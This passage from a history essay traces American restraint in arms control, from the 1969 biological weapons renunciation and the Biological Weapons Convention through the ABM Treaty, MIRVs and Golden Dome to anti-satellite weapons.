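By January 1970 Fort Detrick had reduced its research by about a third and its staff by about 15%. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* (1970) estimated that destroying the weapons would take about a year and suggested inviting international observers. It also proposed announcing that the government would not keep the production plant in reserve for future programmes. The army and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep Fort Detrick at half capacity, while other Pentagon officials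 preferred to hand its laboratories to the health department.

The army destroyed its anti-personnel stocks between May 1971 and May 1972, and its stocks of crop diseases soon afterwards. The government turned the Pine Bluff plant into a centre for research on toxic substances and gave part of Fort Detrick to cancer researchers. Restarting production would then have taken years rather than Wheeler's 30 days.

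In 1975 a Senate investigation found that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory, despite the president's order to destroy such stocks. The amount was trivial compared with the old arsenal, but the discovery showed that even the White House could not be sure everyone had obeyed.

### A treaty without inspectors

The negotiations in Geneva were deadlocked until March 1971, when the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty and proposed one on biological weapons alone. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped by showing that Washington was willing to negotiate. The text was ready by September, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

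Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins. The treaty therefore allows defensive research, and whether work is permitted depends a good deal on its purpose, as it did under Nixon's order.

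The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the great powers can veto action. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto over atomic violations. In November 1969 Kissinger noted that the British draft lacked on-site inspection and that nobody thought the United States should accept it as it stood. The treaty that the United States signed two and a half years later also lacked on-site inspection.

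The most likely explanation is that Washington thought verification mattered less for a weapon it considered nearly useless. It had already decided to give up biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept them, so a weak treaty looked better than none. Inspection would also have been very hard, because biological weapons can be made in much less space than a uranium plant needs, with equipment that looks like a vaccine factory's.

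### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928 and expanded the work after signing the convention. In the early 1970s, prominent Soviet scientists, including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that new genetic methods could produce better weapons. Alongside the military's existing laboratories, the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines.

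Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet program employed more than 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. The program's stocks and production capacity ran to many tons, compared with the pounds Wheeler had described. Unlike the American arsenal, it also included contagious diseases.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the deaths, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Meselson, who had helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons, considered the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he led a team to the city. Its findings, published in 1994, showed that nearly all the victims had lived or worked along a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

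Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

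### Why Moscow did not believe it

In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe a word of Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. There was quite strong evidence against this, since the United States had closed a factory, dismissed staff and destroyed weapons. But a state that intended to cheat could have done all of that and built a smaller plant elsewhere, and the Soviet Union then did roughly this itself.

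An October 1969 draft of the NSSM 59 report cited Soviet documents showing that Moscow already expected NATO to use biological weapons in a war. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that US intelligence had used double agents to tell the Soviets that the American programme was continuing in secret, apparently to make them waste money. If the story reached the Soviet leadership, US intelligence was undermining a renunciation that others in the American government wanted Moscow to believe.

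The effect of this disbelief is harder to judge. Alibek was a young man when the convention opened for signature and had no part in the decision to expand. Scientists who were breaking a treaty must also have found it comforting to think that the Americans were breaking it too. Ovchinnikov's case for new weapons rested on the promise of genetics, which would have tempted the Soviet military whatever it believed about Fort Detrick.

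### Did going first weaken the treaty?

Regis calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others went on making biological weapons. A narrower criticism is that the United States had nothing left to trade for inspections once it had promised to destroy its weapons unconditionally.

Some officials worried about this at the time. Kissinger's memo on toxins listed the argument that giving them all up unilaterally might weaken the American case for verification in later talks. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, disagreed.

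Nothing in the Soviet Union's earlier conduct suggests that it would have accepted inspectors in exchange for a few hundred pounds of American biological agents, as critics assume. It had resisted intrusive inspection in 1946, when the United States was offering to give up the atomic bomb, and again during the test ban talks. If the American government had held out for inspections, it would probably have got no treaty, kept its weapons plant and still faced a secret Soviet programme. However, renouncing the weapons first did make it easier for Washington to accept a weak treaty, because its own decision did not depend on the outcome of the talks.

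Tucker gives a better defence of the renunciation. He thinks many more states would have tried to build biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can know how many programmes governments would have started otherwise. At least two states, Iraq and South Africa, did start programmes in the following years.

Laird had hoped to shield chemical weapons, but that failed too. Congress and the public continued to link them with biological weapons, and the United States made no new chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987.

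### Why the United States never went back

When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961, the United States resumed its own within two weeks. But it did not restart its biological weapons programme, even though it suspected from at least 1980, and knew from 1989, that the Soviet Union was cheating on biological weapons.

The testing moratorium made sense only while both sides observed it, whereas the 1969 case against biological weapons did not depend on Soviet restraint. The review had assumed that a Soviet programme might exist and concluded that American biological weapons would not help counter it. A larger Soviet programme was a reason to spend more on vaccines and detection, which the United States did in the 1980s.

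Restarting the program had also become harder. The plant had a new use, and its staff had left. The United States had ratified the convention in 1975, and a 1989 law made it a crime for Americans to develop biological weapons. Restarting would probably also have ended the convention and freed weaker states to acquire the cheap weapon that Swyter had warned about.

The American renunciation has now lasted 57 years, and governments still argue about one another's compliance with the convention. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and might expose American defence work and commercial secrets. In 2022 Russia became the first country to take a complaint to the Security Council under the convention, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted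 with it. Since 2021 the State Department has stated in its compliance reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and that the United States cannot establish whether China ever eliminated the one it is thought to have had. Russia denies having such a programme, and the convention still gives nobody the power to inspect.

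## 1967 to 2002: limits on missile defence, and none on multiple warheads

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In the same negotiations, the two countries set no limit on how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States was about five years ahead in multiple-warhead technology, and several of its officials wanted to ban it.

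### How a shield can produce more missiles

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads. In February 1967 Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told reporters in London that such systems saved lives and so did not cause an arms race. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought they would cause one, because a country that was no longer sure it could retaliate would buy more warheads until it was. He also thought those warheads would cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

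Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each. Its rival builds interceptors that cost $20 million each, including their share of the radars, and hit 70% of the time. The country responds by adding two warheads to each missile, at $5 million per warhead. These prices are invented to illustrate the competition between missiles and interceptors.

| Step | Warheads | Interceptors | Warheads that get through, on average | Cost of the step |
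|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | none |
| The rival builds two interceptors per warhead | 100 | 200 | 9 | $4 billion |
| The country adds 200 warheads | 300 | 200 | 160 | $1 billion |
| The rival builds up to three interceptors per warhead | 300 | 900 | 8 | $14 billion |

The country has spent $1 billion to undo a $4 billion defence, and more warheads now get through than before anyone built interceptors. To restore its protection, the rival must spend another $14 billion. At three interceptors per warhead, the rival would spend less than the attacker only if each interceptor cost less than about $1.7 million. Decoys favour the attacker even more because they are cheaper than warheads.

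A defence that can't stop a full attack may stop a weakened one. If the rival struck first and destroyed 80 of the 100 missiles on the ground, it would have ten interceptors for each of the 20 warheads left, and almost certainly none would get through. Even a modest defence can therefore look like preparation for a first strike. The side facing the defence also has to order new missiles years ahead, before it knows how well the defence works, so it is likely to build too many.

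### Sentinel and Safeguard

By 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and President Lyndon Johnson was under pressure to build an American one. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) describes how Johnson tried to negotiate first, although he expected "a helluva political crisis" if he did nothing. When he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin kept changing the subject. The Soviet Union was in the middle of a large missile build-up and did not want to negotiate until it had caught up. It had rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964 for the same reason.

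In September 1967 McNamara explained in a speech why a large defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, then announced a small one against China, which did not yet have missiles that could reach the United States. In Kieninger's account, Johnson approved the small system, called Sentinel, to placate the public and the military after his talks with Moscow failed.

Sentinel would have put nuclear-armed interceptors near American cities, and many residents objected. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would use much the same equipment to protect missile bases. He planned to start with two bases and expand to twelve sites with 19 radars and several hundred interceptors. By McNamara's logic, defending bases was less provocative, because it protected America's ability to retaliate without threatening the Soviet Union's. But Nixon also hoped that Safeguard might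 eventually protect cities, and Soviet planners had to allow for that.

That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard while allowing research on other systems. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. Nixon called the result "a major victory", but the narrow margin gave him little reason to expect money for all twelve sites.

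### The treaty, and who was ahead

By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened that November, the Soviet Union wanted to limit missile defences, which Kieninger attributes to the cost of a defensive race. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. According to the summaries by the State Department and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), it set these limits:

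- Neither country could build a nationwide defence.
- Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, at least 1,300 kilometres apart.
- Each site could have no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers.
- New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors.
- Neither country could develop ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space.

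The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately left each other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. In 1974 they reduced the allowance to one missile defence site each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* records that the Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow and the United States kept its defence of the missiles near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

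The Grand Forks missile defence site, which the treaty allowed, became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The next day the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the army shut it down early in 1976. Its hundred interceptors could not protect the base against the many warheads the Soviet Union was by then adding to its missiles, and the interceptors' nuclear explosions might have blinded the site's radars.

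It is hard to say which country was ahead in missile defence, because the Soviet Union led in deployment and the United States led in the technology that a larger system would need. The Soviet Union had deployed first and eventually had 64 interceptors around Moscow, but its radars could guide them against only a few targets at a time. The American Safeguard system had much better computers and electronically steered radars that could track many objects at once. An unrestricted race would probably have favoured the Americans, which may be another reason why Moscow became interested in limits. Neither country was close to being able to stop a large attack, so the technical lead that the United States gave up in the treaty could not yet have provided real protection.

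Some American officials saw an advantage in the missile defence system around Moscow. In July 1970 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told Kissinger that it would be "easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress" if the Soviets kept it.

### The weapon that nobody limited

MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) are several warheads on one missile, each sent to its own target. Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968, and its air force began deploying them in June 1970. The Soviet Union first tested true MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in 1974, so the United States led by about five years in testing and four in deployment.

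MIRVs were dangerous because they gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all 100 missiles to destroy 50. With three per missile, it could destroy all 100 by firing 67 and have 33 left.

A ban on MIRVs had to come before a country had tested them thoroughly. The United States could watch Soviet flight tests with satellites and radars, but after testing was done, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo held one warhead or several. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of its land-based MIRVs and planned 21 more over the next year.

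Gerard Smith, who was about to lead the American delegation to SALT, proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no more launchers, no missile defences and no multiple warheads (MIRVs). He told Nixon's advisers that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Without such limits, according to a memo to Kissinger that June, the Soviet Union might fit eight warheads to each of 400 heavy missiles. It would then have 3,200 accurate warheads to fire at American missile bases, and Safeguard would have a few hundred interceptors to stop them.

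Nixon did not allow Smith to make the offer. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, had called for a halt to testing in April, and Kissinger advised against it because it would tie the president's hands. In the spring of 1970 the Senate backed Brooke's call to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons by 72 votes to 6, so the White House had to propose something. The two governments then made offers that suited their own positions:

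| | American proposal, April 1970 | Soviet reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| Inspectors on site | required | none |

The United States had already done much of its testing and could have gone on building up a stock, while the Soviet Union still had to test and could have used the time to catch up. The motive is much less doubtful here than in Baruch's case. Kieninger concludes that the White House wrote its offer to satisfy Congress and added inspection terms it knew Moscow would refuse. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes Kissinger's memoirs, in which he wrote that the proposal would give the government "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

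On 1 December 1970, the president's outside advisers on arms control again urged a ban on MIRV tests. They thought this might be the last chance to prevent a Soviet MIRV. They considered on-site inspection unnecessary and pointed out that the United States had never proposed a test ban without it. They saw an advantage even in a ban that only froze Soviet work at a primitive level. James Killian, one of the advisers, had made the same case for the nuclear test pause in 1958. Kissinger (1970) replied on Christmas Eve that he doubted Moscow was serious.

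### Why a frozen lead was not enough

A test ban would have preserved the American lead in MIRVs, but Nixon and Kissinger wanted to use that lead. Nixon told his military chiefs in 1971, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves". The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based ones and Congress was reluctant to pay for more. Putting extra warheads on existing missiles was a cheap way to stay ahead.

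In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the analyst Michael Krepon adds that military planners wanted more warheads to aim at Soviet missiles. He doubts that Soviet missile defence was the main reason for MIRVs, because the United States kept adding them after the ABM Treaty confined that defence to a small area. McNamara's theory explains fairly well how the MIRV programme began, but not why it continued.

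Alongside the treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a five-year agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, including about 1,600 land-based ones for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. It did not limit the number of warheads. Kissinger assured senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last the five years even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. But Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. From 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force, and by the mid-1980s it had more than 6,000, roughly three times the American number. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes how a couple of hundred such Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's best land-based ones in a surprise attack.

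In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought more carefully about "the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs. But he had already described the problem in a memo to Nixon in July 1970, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist*, the Senate had warned him too. He seems to have understood the danger and accepted it, perhaps because he expected the American lead to be worth more than it was.

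It is uncertain whether a better offer would have worked. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept a test ban that left it permanently behind, although Smith thought Moscow might stop building missiles in return for a ban. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks. He also doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept limits on both MIRVs and missile defence and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. The United States would have risked little by trying, since it could have resumed its tests if Moscow refused.

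### From Star Wars to withdrawal

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was to study lasers and other weapons that could destroy missiles from the ground or from space. Many of these weapons could also have destroyed satellites. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set the condition that such a system could be deployed only if adding defences was cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome them. This is the comparison in the table of interceptors and warheads.

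The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of space-based missile defences as well as their deployment. In October 1985 Reagan's government announced a new interpretation, under which the ban covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. The United States could then develop and test lasers and other devices that worked on new physical principles, though not deploy them. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, rejected this reading. So did Senator Sam Nunn, a Democratic defence specialist who studied the negotiating record. Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the original interpretation, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

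At Reykjavik in October 1986 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined SDI to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, although the programme was many years from producing a working defence. The Soviet Union had been breaking the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

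By then the Cold War was ending. The United States had spent roughly $30 billion on SDI by 1993 without deploying any of it, and it cut funding for space-based weapons. Interest in a smaller defence revived after North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. A 1999 law called for a national defence as soon as it was technically possible. *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (Boese, 2000) reported official estimates of three to five times the $12.7 billion that the Pentagon usually quoted. After the system failed to hit its target in two of three tests, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

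In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States left in June 2002. He said the country needed protection from "rogue states" such as North Korea and Iran, according to *Anti-satellite weapons are creating space hazards* (Bateman, 2022). Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not start an immediate build-up. It had just agreed to reduce its deployed warheads, and the few interceptors that Bush planned could not have stopped the rest.

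But the Russian response ended the best chance of undoing the MIRV decision. A 1993 treaty, START II, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but the Russian parliament had made its approval depend on the ABM Treaty. The day after the American withdrawal, Russia announced that START II no longer bound it. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons that he said would get past American defences, and said Russia had built them because of the withdrawal. That was sixteen years after the withdrawal, and Russia may have had other reasons to build them.

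### Golden Dome

The United States put its first long-range interceptors into service in Alaska and California in 2004 and had 44 by 2017, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from missiles fired by any enemy, including Russia and China.

The plan has since become more modest. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would give priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon aims to have a first version working by the summer of 2028, mostly by connecting existing equipment, and to finish the system in 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground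 tests for interceptors that would orbit the Earth, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would meet Trump's order. The Pentagon had not told the budget office what it planned to build, so the two figures may describe different systems.

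Orbiting interceptors account for over 60% of the larger estimate. They would attack missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight, before the warheads separate, so adding warheads to a missile would not help the attacker. But satellites in low orbits keep moving, so most are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports the budget office's finding that the United States would need 7,800 interceptors, at $22 million each, to engage just ten missiles at once. By proportion, an enemy that launched one more missile at the same time would force the United States to buy about 780 more interceptors, which would cost about $17 billion and need replacing every five years. An intercontinental missile costs far less, so at these prices the defence fails Nitze's test by a wide margin.

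Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon wanted another $17 billion through a special budget bill that now looks unlikely to pass. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion instead and asked for an independent cost estimate. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the programme's deputy director says the budget delay is not a concern, but Guetlein had warned in August that uncertain funding put the whole programme at risk. In Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026), a former defence official doubts the programme will survive a change of president.

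### Thirty years of restraint, or a weapon that did not work?

Supporters of the ABM Treaty can point out that neither superpower built a nationwide missile defence in thirty years, although both had the money and engineers to try. The treaty also survived a hostile president, a Soviet violation and the collapse of the Soviet Union. At least once it held back work an American administration wanted to do, when Congress blocked the SDI tests.

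A less flattering reading is that the two countries limited missile defence only because it did not work. The closure of Grand Forks strongly supports this, since the United States gave up its one permitted site when no treaty required it to. The American decision on MIRVs does too. MIRVs worked, cost little and gave the United States a clear lead, and the White House made sure they were not banned, although the case for limiting them was at least as good as the case for limiting missile defence and tests were easy to watch.

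The United States withdrew from the treaty before it had a reliable missile defence, and its interceptors were still missing their targets in 2000, so technical failure does not explain why the treaty ended when it did. Russia's position had changed more than the technology. In 1972 the Soviet Union could respond to an American defence by adding hundreds of warheads a year, but by 2002 Russia was poor and reducing its forces. The treaty therefore seems to have lasted while missile defence offered little protection and Moscow could easily overcome it.

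The United States also lost fairly little by giving up missile defence, because it could still deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) similarly finds that great powers have not clearly restricted the development of any powerful weapon that lacked a ready substitute. The real sacrifice was a few years of SDI testing, which Congress imposed against the president's wishes.

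## 1958 to 2026: anti-satellite weapons

An anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) destroys or disables satellites. From the late 1950s until 1977, American presidents built only two small systems and rejected more ambitious ones, even after the Soviet Union began testing its own in 1968. The United States then developed a much better weapon, destroyed a satellite with it in 1985, and cancelled it in 1988 because Congress would not allow more tests. In 2022, the United States became the first country to promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests.

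### Why the country with more to lose might hold back

The United States depended on satellites more than the Soviet Union did. Soviet spies could learn a great deal from American newspapers, but the Soviet Union was a closed society. The first successful American photographic satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. American forces also operated far from home and came to rely on satellites to communicate and navigate, while most Soviet forces could use land lines.

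Suppose that in a war American satellites are worth 10 points to the United States, and Soviet satellites do it 3 points of harm. With these invented numbers, the United States ends up with the following totals:

| | Soviet Union spares American satellites | Soviet Union destroys them |
|---|---|---|
| **United States spares Soviet satellites** | 7 | −3 |
| **United States destroys them** | 10 | 0 |

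The United States does better if both sides spare satellites than if both attack them, as long as its own satellites help it more than Soviet satellites hurt it. But if the Soviet Union is going to attack anyway, the United States is better off with an anti-satellite weapon than without one. Its dependence on satellites is therefore a good reason for reciprocal restraint. It justifies unilateral restraint only if an American weapon would make a Soviet weapon or attack more likely.

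The same numbers suggest that an American weapon would be a poor deterrent. If each side destroyed the other's satellites, the United States would lose more, so the Soviet Union would have little to fear from the exchange. *Restraint, Not Superiority, in Space* (Bateman, 2021) attributes this argument to Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser.

The Soviet Union had less obvious reasons to agree to leave satellites alone. One was that some satellites served both sides by warning of missile attacks or checking that the other side was keeping to a treaty. Attacking them might also have started a nuclear war.

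### Two nuclear systems in the Pacific

Eisenhower wanted other countries to accept that satellites could lawfully pass over their territory. He limited one anti-satellite (ASAT) project to study and forbade any publicity about it. In Mowthorpe's *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs*, Herbert York explains the order by saying that "we didn't want anybody else interfering with our satellites". But in 1959 the United States carried out the world's first ASAT test, in which a missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite. The historian Asif Siddiqi considers early American ASAT work the first major stimulus to the Soviet programme.

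Kennedy's government feared that the Soviet Union would put nuclear bombs into orbit. As a precaution, the army adapted a missile defence interceptor and based it on Kwajalein Atoll in 1963. The air force had a second system ready on Johnston Island the next year. Both used nuclear warheads, which could destroy a satellite without hitting it. The explosion could also have disabled American satellites, as high-altitude nuclear tests had shown, so officials thought the weapons were of very limited use. The army's system was out of service by 1966.

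### What the Outer Space Treaty bans

Kennedy's officials also considered a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to rule out an option they might need one day. Gallagher and Sankaran's *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* uses the negotiations that followed as an example of how easily a rival can misread an offer of restraint. When the head of the American arms control agency raised the idea in October 1962, the Soviets turned it down because they assumed it would cover ballistic missiles and require inspectors. A year later Raymond Garthoff, then at the State Department, explained that it would do neither, and the Soviets responded favourably. A UN resolution followed in 1963 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

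The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from the Moon. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, even if the missiles carry nuclear warheads. The 1963 test ban does prohibit testing those missiles with a nuclear explosion.

The United States gave up little by signing the treaty, because its long-range missiles could already deliver nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's science adviser had called delivering them from orbit "clumsy and ineffective". No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon into orbit since. In 2024, however, American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty.

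### A Soviet weapon and no American answer

The Soviet weapon was a satellite that manoeuvred close to its target and exploded, spraying it with metal. After the first tests in 1968 the Pentagon warned of a "hunter-killer satellite", but an interagency group judged that the Soviet effort was limited. Nixon, who did not want to disturb the strategic arms talks, refused to approve a new American weapon. His government made its satellites less vulnerable instead. It also funded a little research on a non-nuclear interceptor that would destroy satellites by ramming them, so that the United States could build one faster if it had to.

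York later described this as part of twenty years of presidential restraint on ASATs. That is fair if it means that presidents rejected ambitious programmes, but the United States had a working weapon on Johnston Island for much of that time.

In 1970 the Pentagon put the Johnston Island system on standby, partly to save money, and some officials hoped the Soviets would show restraint in return. When the Soviet tests stopped in 1971, those officials took this as the response they had hoped for. Gallagher and Sankaran doubt that interpretation, because a Soviet military study from 1972 still listed both Pacific systems as active. Bateman thinks the Soviets stopped mainly because of the arms talks. The American decision probably had little influence, since the Soviet military does not seem to have noticed it.

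The 1972 arms agreements protected the satellites used to check compliance, but did not limit anti-satellite weapons. In the early 1980s Soviet officials told Garthoff that they would eagerly have accepted a ban on testing and deploying these weapons. They said they had felt too weak to propose one because they thought the American programme was more advanced. They may have exaggerated, since they were speaking a decade later, while the Soviet government was campaigning against American space weapons. But Nixon's government never asked the Soviet Union about a ban, preferring informal restraint that it could drop whenever it wanted.

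### Why Ford changed course

In 1976 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and Ford's government reconsidered its policy. The physicist Solomon Buchsbaum, who led the review, was less worried about the Soviet ASAT than about what other Soviet satellites could now do. Some used radar to look for ships and might have guided attacks on American aircraft carriers in a war. Buchsbaum concluded that the Soviets should not have "an exclusive sanctuary in space". Ford ordered a new anti-satellite weapon in January 1977, in his last days in office.

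Historians disagree about why Ford wanted an anti-satellite weapon. Gallagher and Sankaran write that the government took the Soviet tests as a rejection of restraint and wanted a weapon to deter attacks on American satellites. Bateman argues that Ford wanted to be able to destroy the Soviet satellites that supported military operations. Bateman's explanation is more convincing, since Ford's national security adviser did not believe the weapon would deter anyone.

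Dependence on satellites therefore explains only part of American policy. By 1977 the United States depended on them more than it had under Eisenhower, but it ordered the weapon anyway because Soviet satellites had also become more dangerous. In the table's terms, the harm had grown from 3 points towards 10. The physicist Ash Carter, a future defence secretary, argued in 1985 that the safer satellites are from attack, the more tempting it is to use them for threatening purposes, and the more pressure builds to shoot them down.

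### Jimmy Carter's two tracks

President Jimmy Carter wanted a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and he continued Gerald Ford's programme as a way to put pressure on Moscow. In November 1977 he wrote to Brezhnev that the United States had "voluntarily foregone" a weapon like the Soviet one, although it could build one. The letter appears in Christopher Ford's *Arms Control in Outer Space* (2020), a State Department paper. The United States had forgone the Soviet design, but Carter's claim was rather misleading because the Pentagon was by then developing a better one.

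Carter did not allow tests in space for the time being, and the Soviets suspended theirs during the talks. The two sides met in Helsinki, Bern and Vienna between June 1978 and June 1979. They agreed in principle not to attack each other's satellites in peacetime, but disagreed about what counted as a weapon. The Soviets wanted limits on the American space shuttle, which could approach a satellite and perhaps carry it off.

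They also disagreed about testing, because the two programmes were at different stages. The Soviet weapon was simple but ready for use, while the American one was more advanced but untested. A short pause would have suited Washington, which could have kept working in the laboratory. But *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, points out that a permanent ban might have left the United States behind for good. The United States therefore had the same reason to object to a freeze that the Soviet Union had had over MIRVs.

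Bateman thinks a pause in testing was within reach when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the talks in December 1979. That may be too optimistic. The negotiators had stopped meeting six months earlier because neither side could go further without new instructions.

### Congress stops the tests

The Soviet Union tested its anti-satellite (ASAT) weapon for the twentieth and last time in 1982. In August 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, announced a unilateral halt to tests, and Moscow proposed a treaty under which both sides would scrap their ASATs. The offer came five months after Reagan announced SDI, his missile defence programme, and the treaty would also have banned the space-based weapons that SDI needed.

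Reagan's government told Congress in March 1984 that it had found no further limits on space weapons that would serve American interests. In private, though, Reagan told his advisers that year that he was willing to negotiate an end to ASATs, and Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, agreed that the military could manage without the new weapon. But SDI and ASATs overlapped so much that a ban on one would have restricted the other, and Reagan chose to protect SDI.

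For the 1985 budget year, Congress allowed funding for no more than three tests against objects in space, and only after the president had certified, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons. On 13 September 1985 an F-15 fighter launched a missile carrying a small spinning cylinder with eight infrared telescopes. The cylinder steered itself into an old American satellite and destroyed it.

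That December Congress banned further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union tested again. It kept the ban for the next two years, despite a veto threat from Reagan. In February 1988 Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci cancelled the programme and cited the ban as a reason.

Congress had in effect made the Soviet halt reciprocal, without a treaty and against the president's wishes. The United States gave up a weapon that had just worked, which makes this a stronger case of restraint than the closure of the Grand Forks missile defence site. Watkins's remark suggests that the weapon was of little value to the armed forces, but the Pentagon had wanted to keep it. The case also shows how a limit on testing can end a programme.

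### Four more satellites

After the 1985 test, no country destroyed a satellite for more than 21 years. The United States continued some research. Donald Rumsfeld became defence secretary in 2001 with a plan to keep the country permanently ahead in space. He thought other countries would decide that competing was pointless if the American lead was large enough.

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. According to press reports that Bateman cites, the American government knew about the test beforehand but did not object, because it wanted to keep its own missile defence options open. Three other countries, including the United States, later destroyed their own satellites with missiles.

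| Test | Height of the target | Debris |
|---|---|---|
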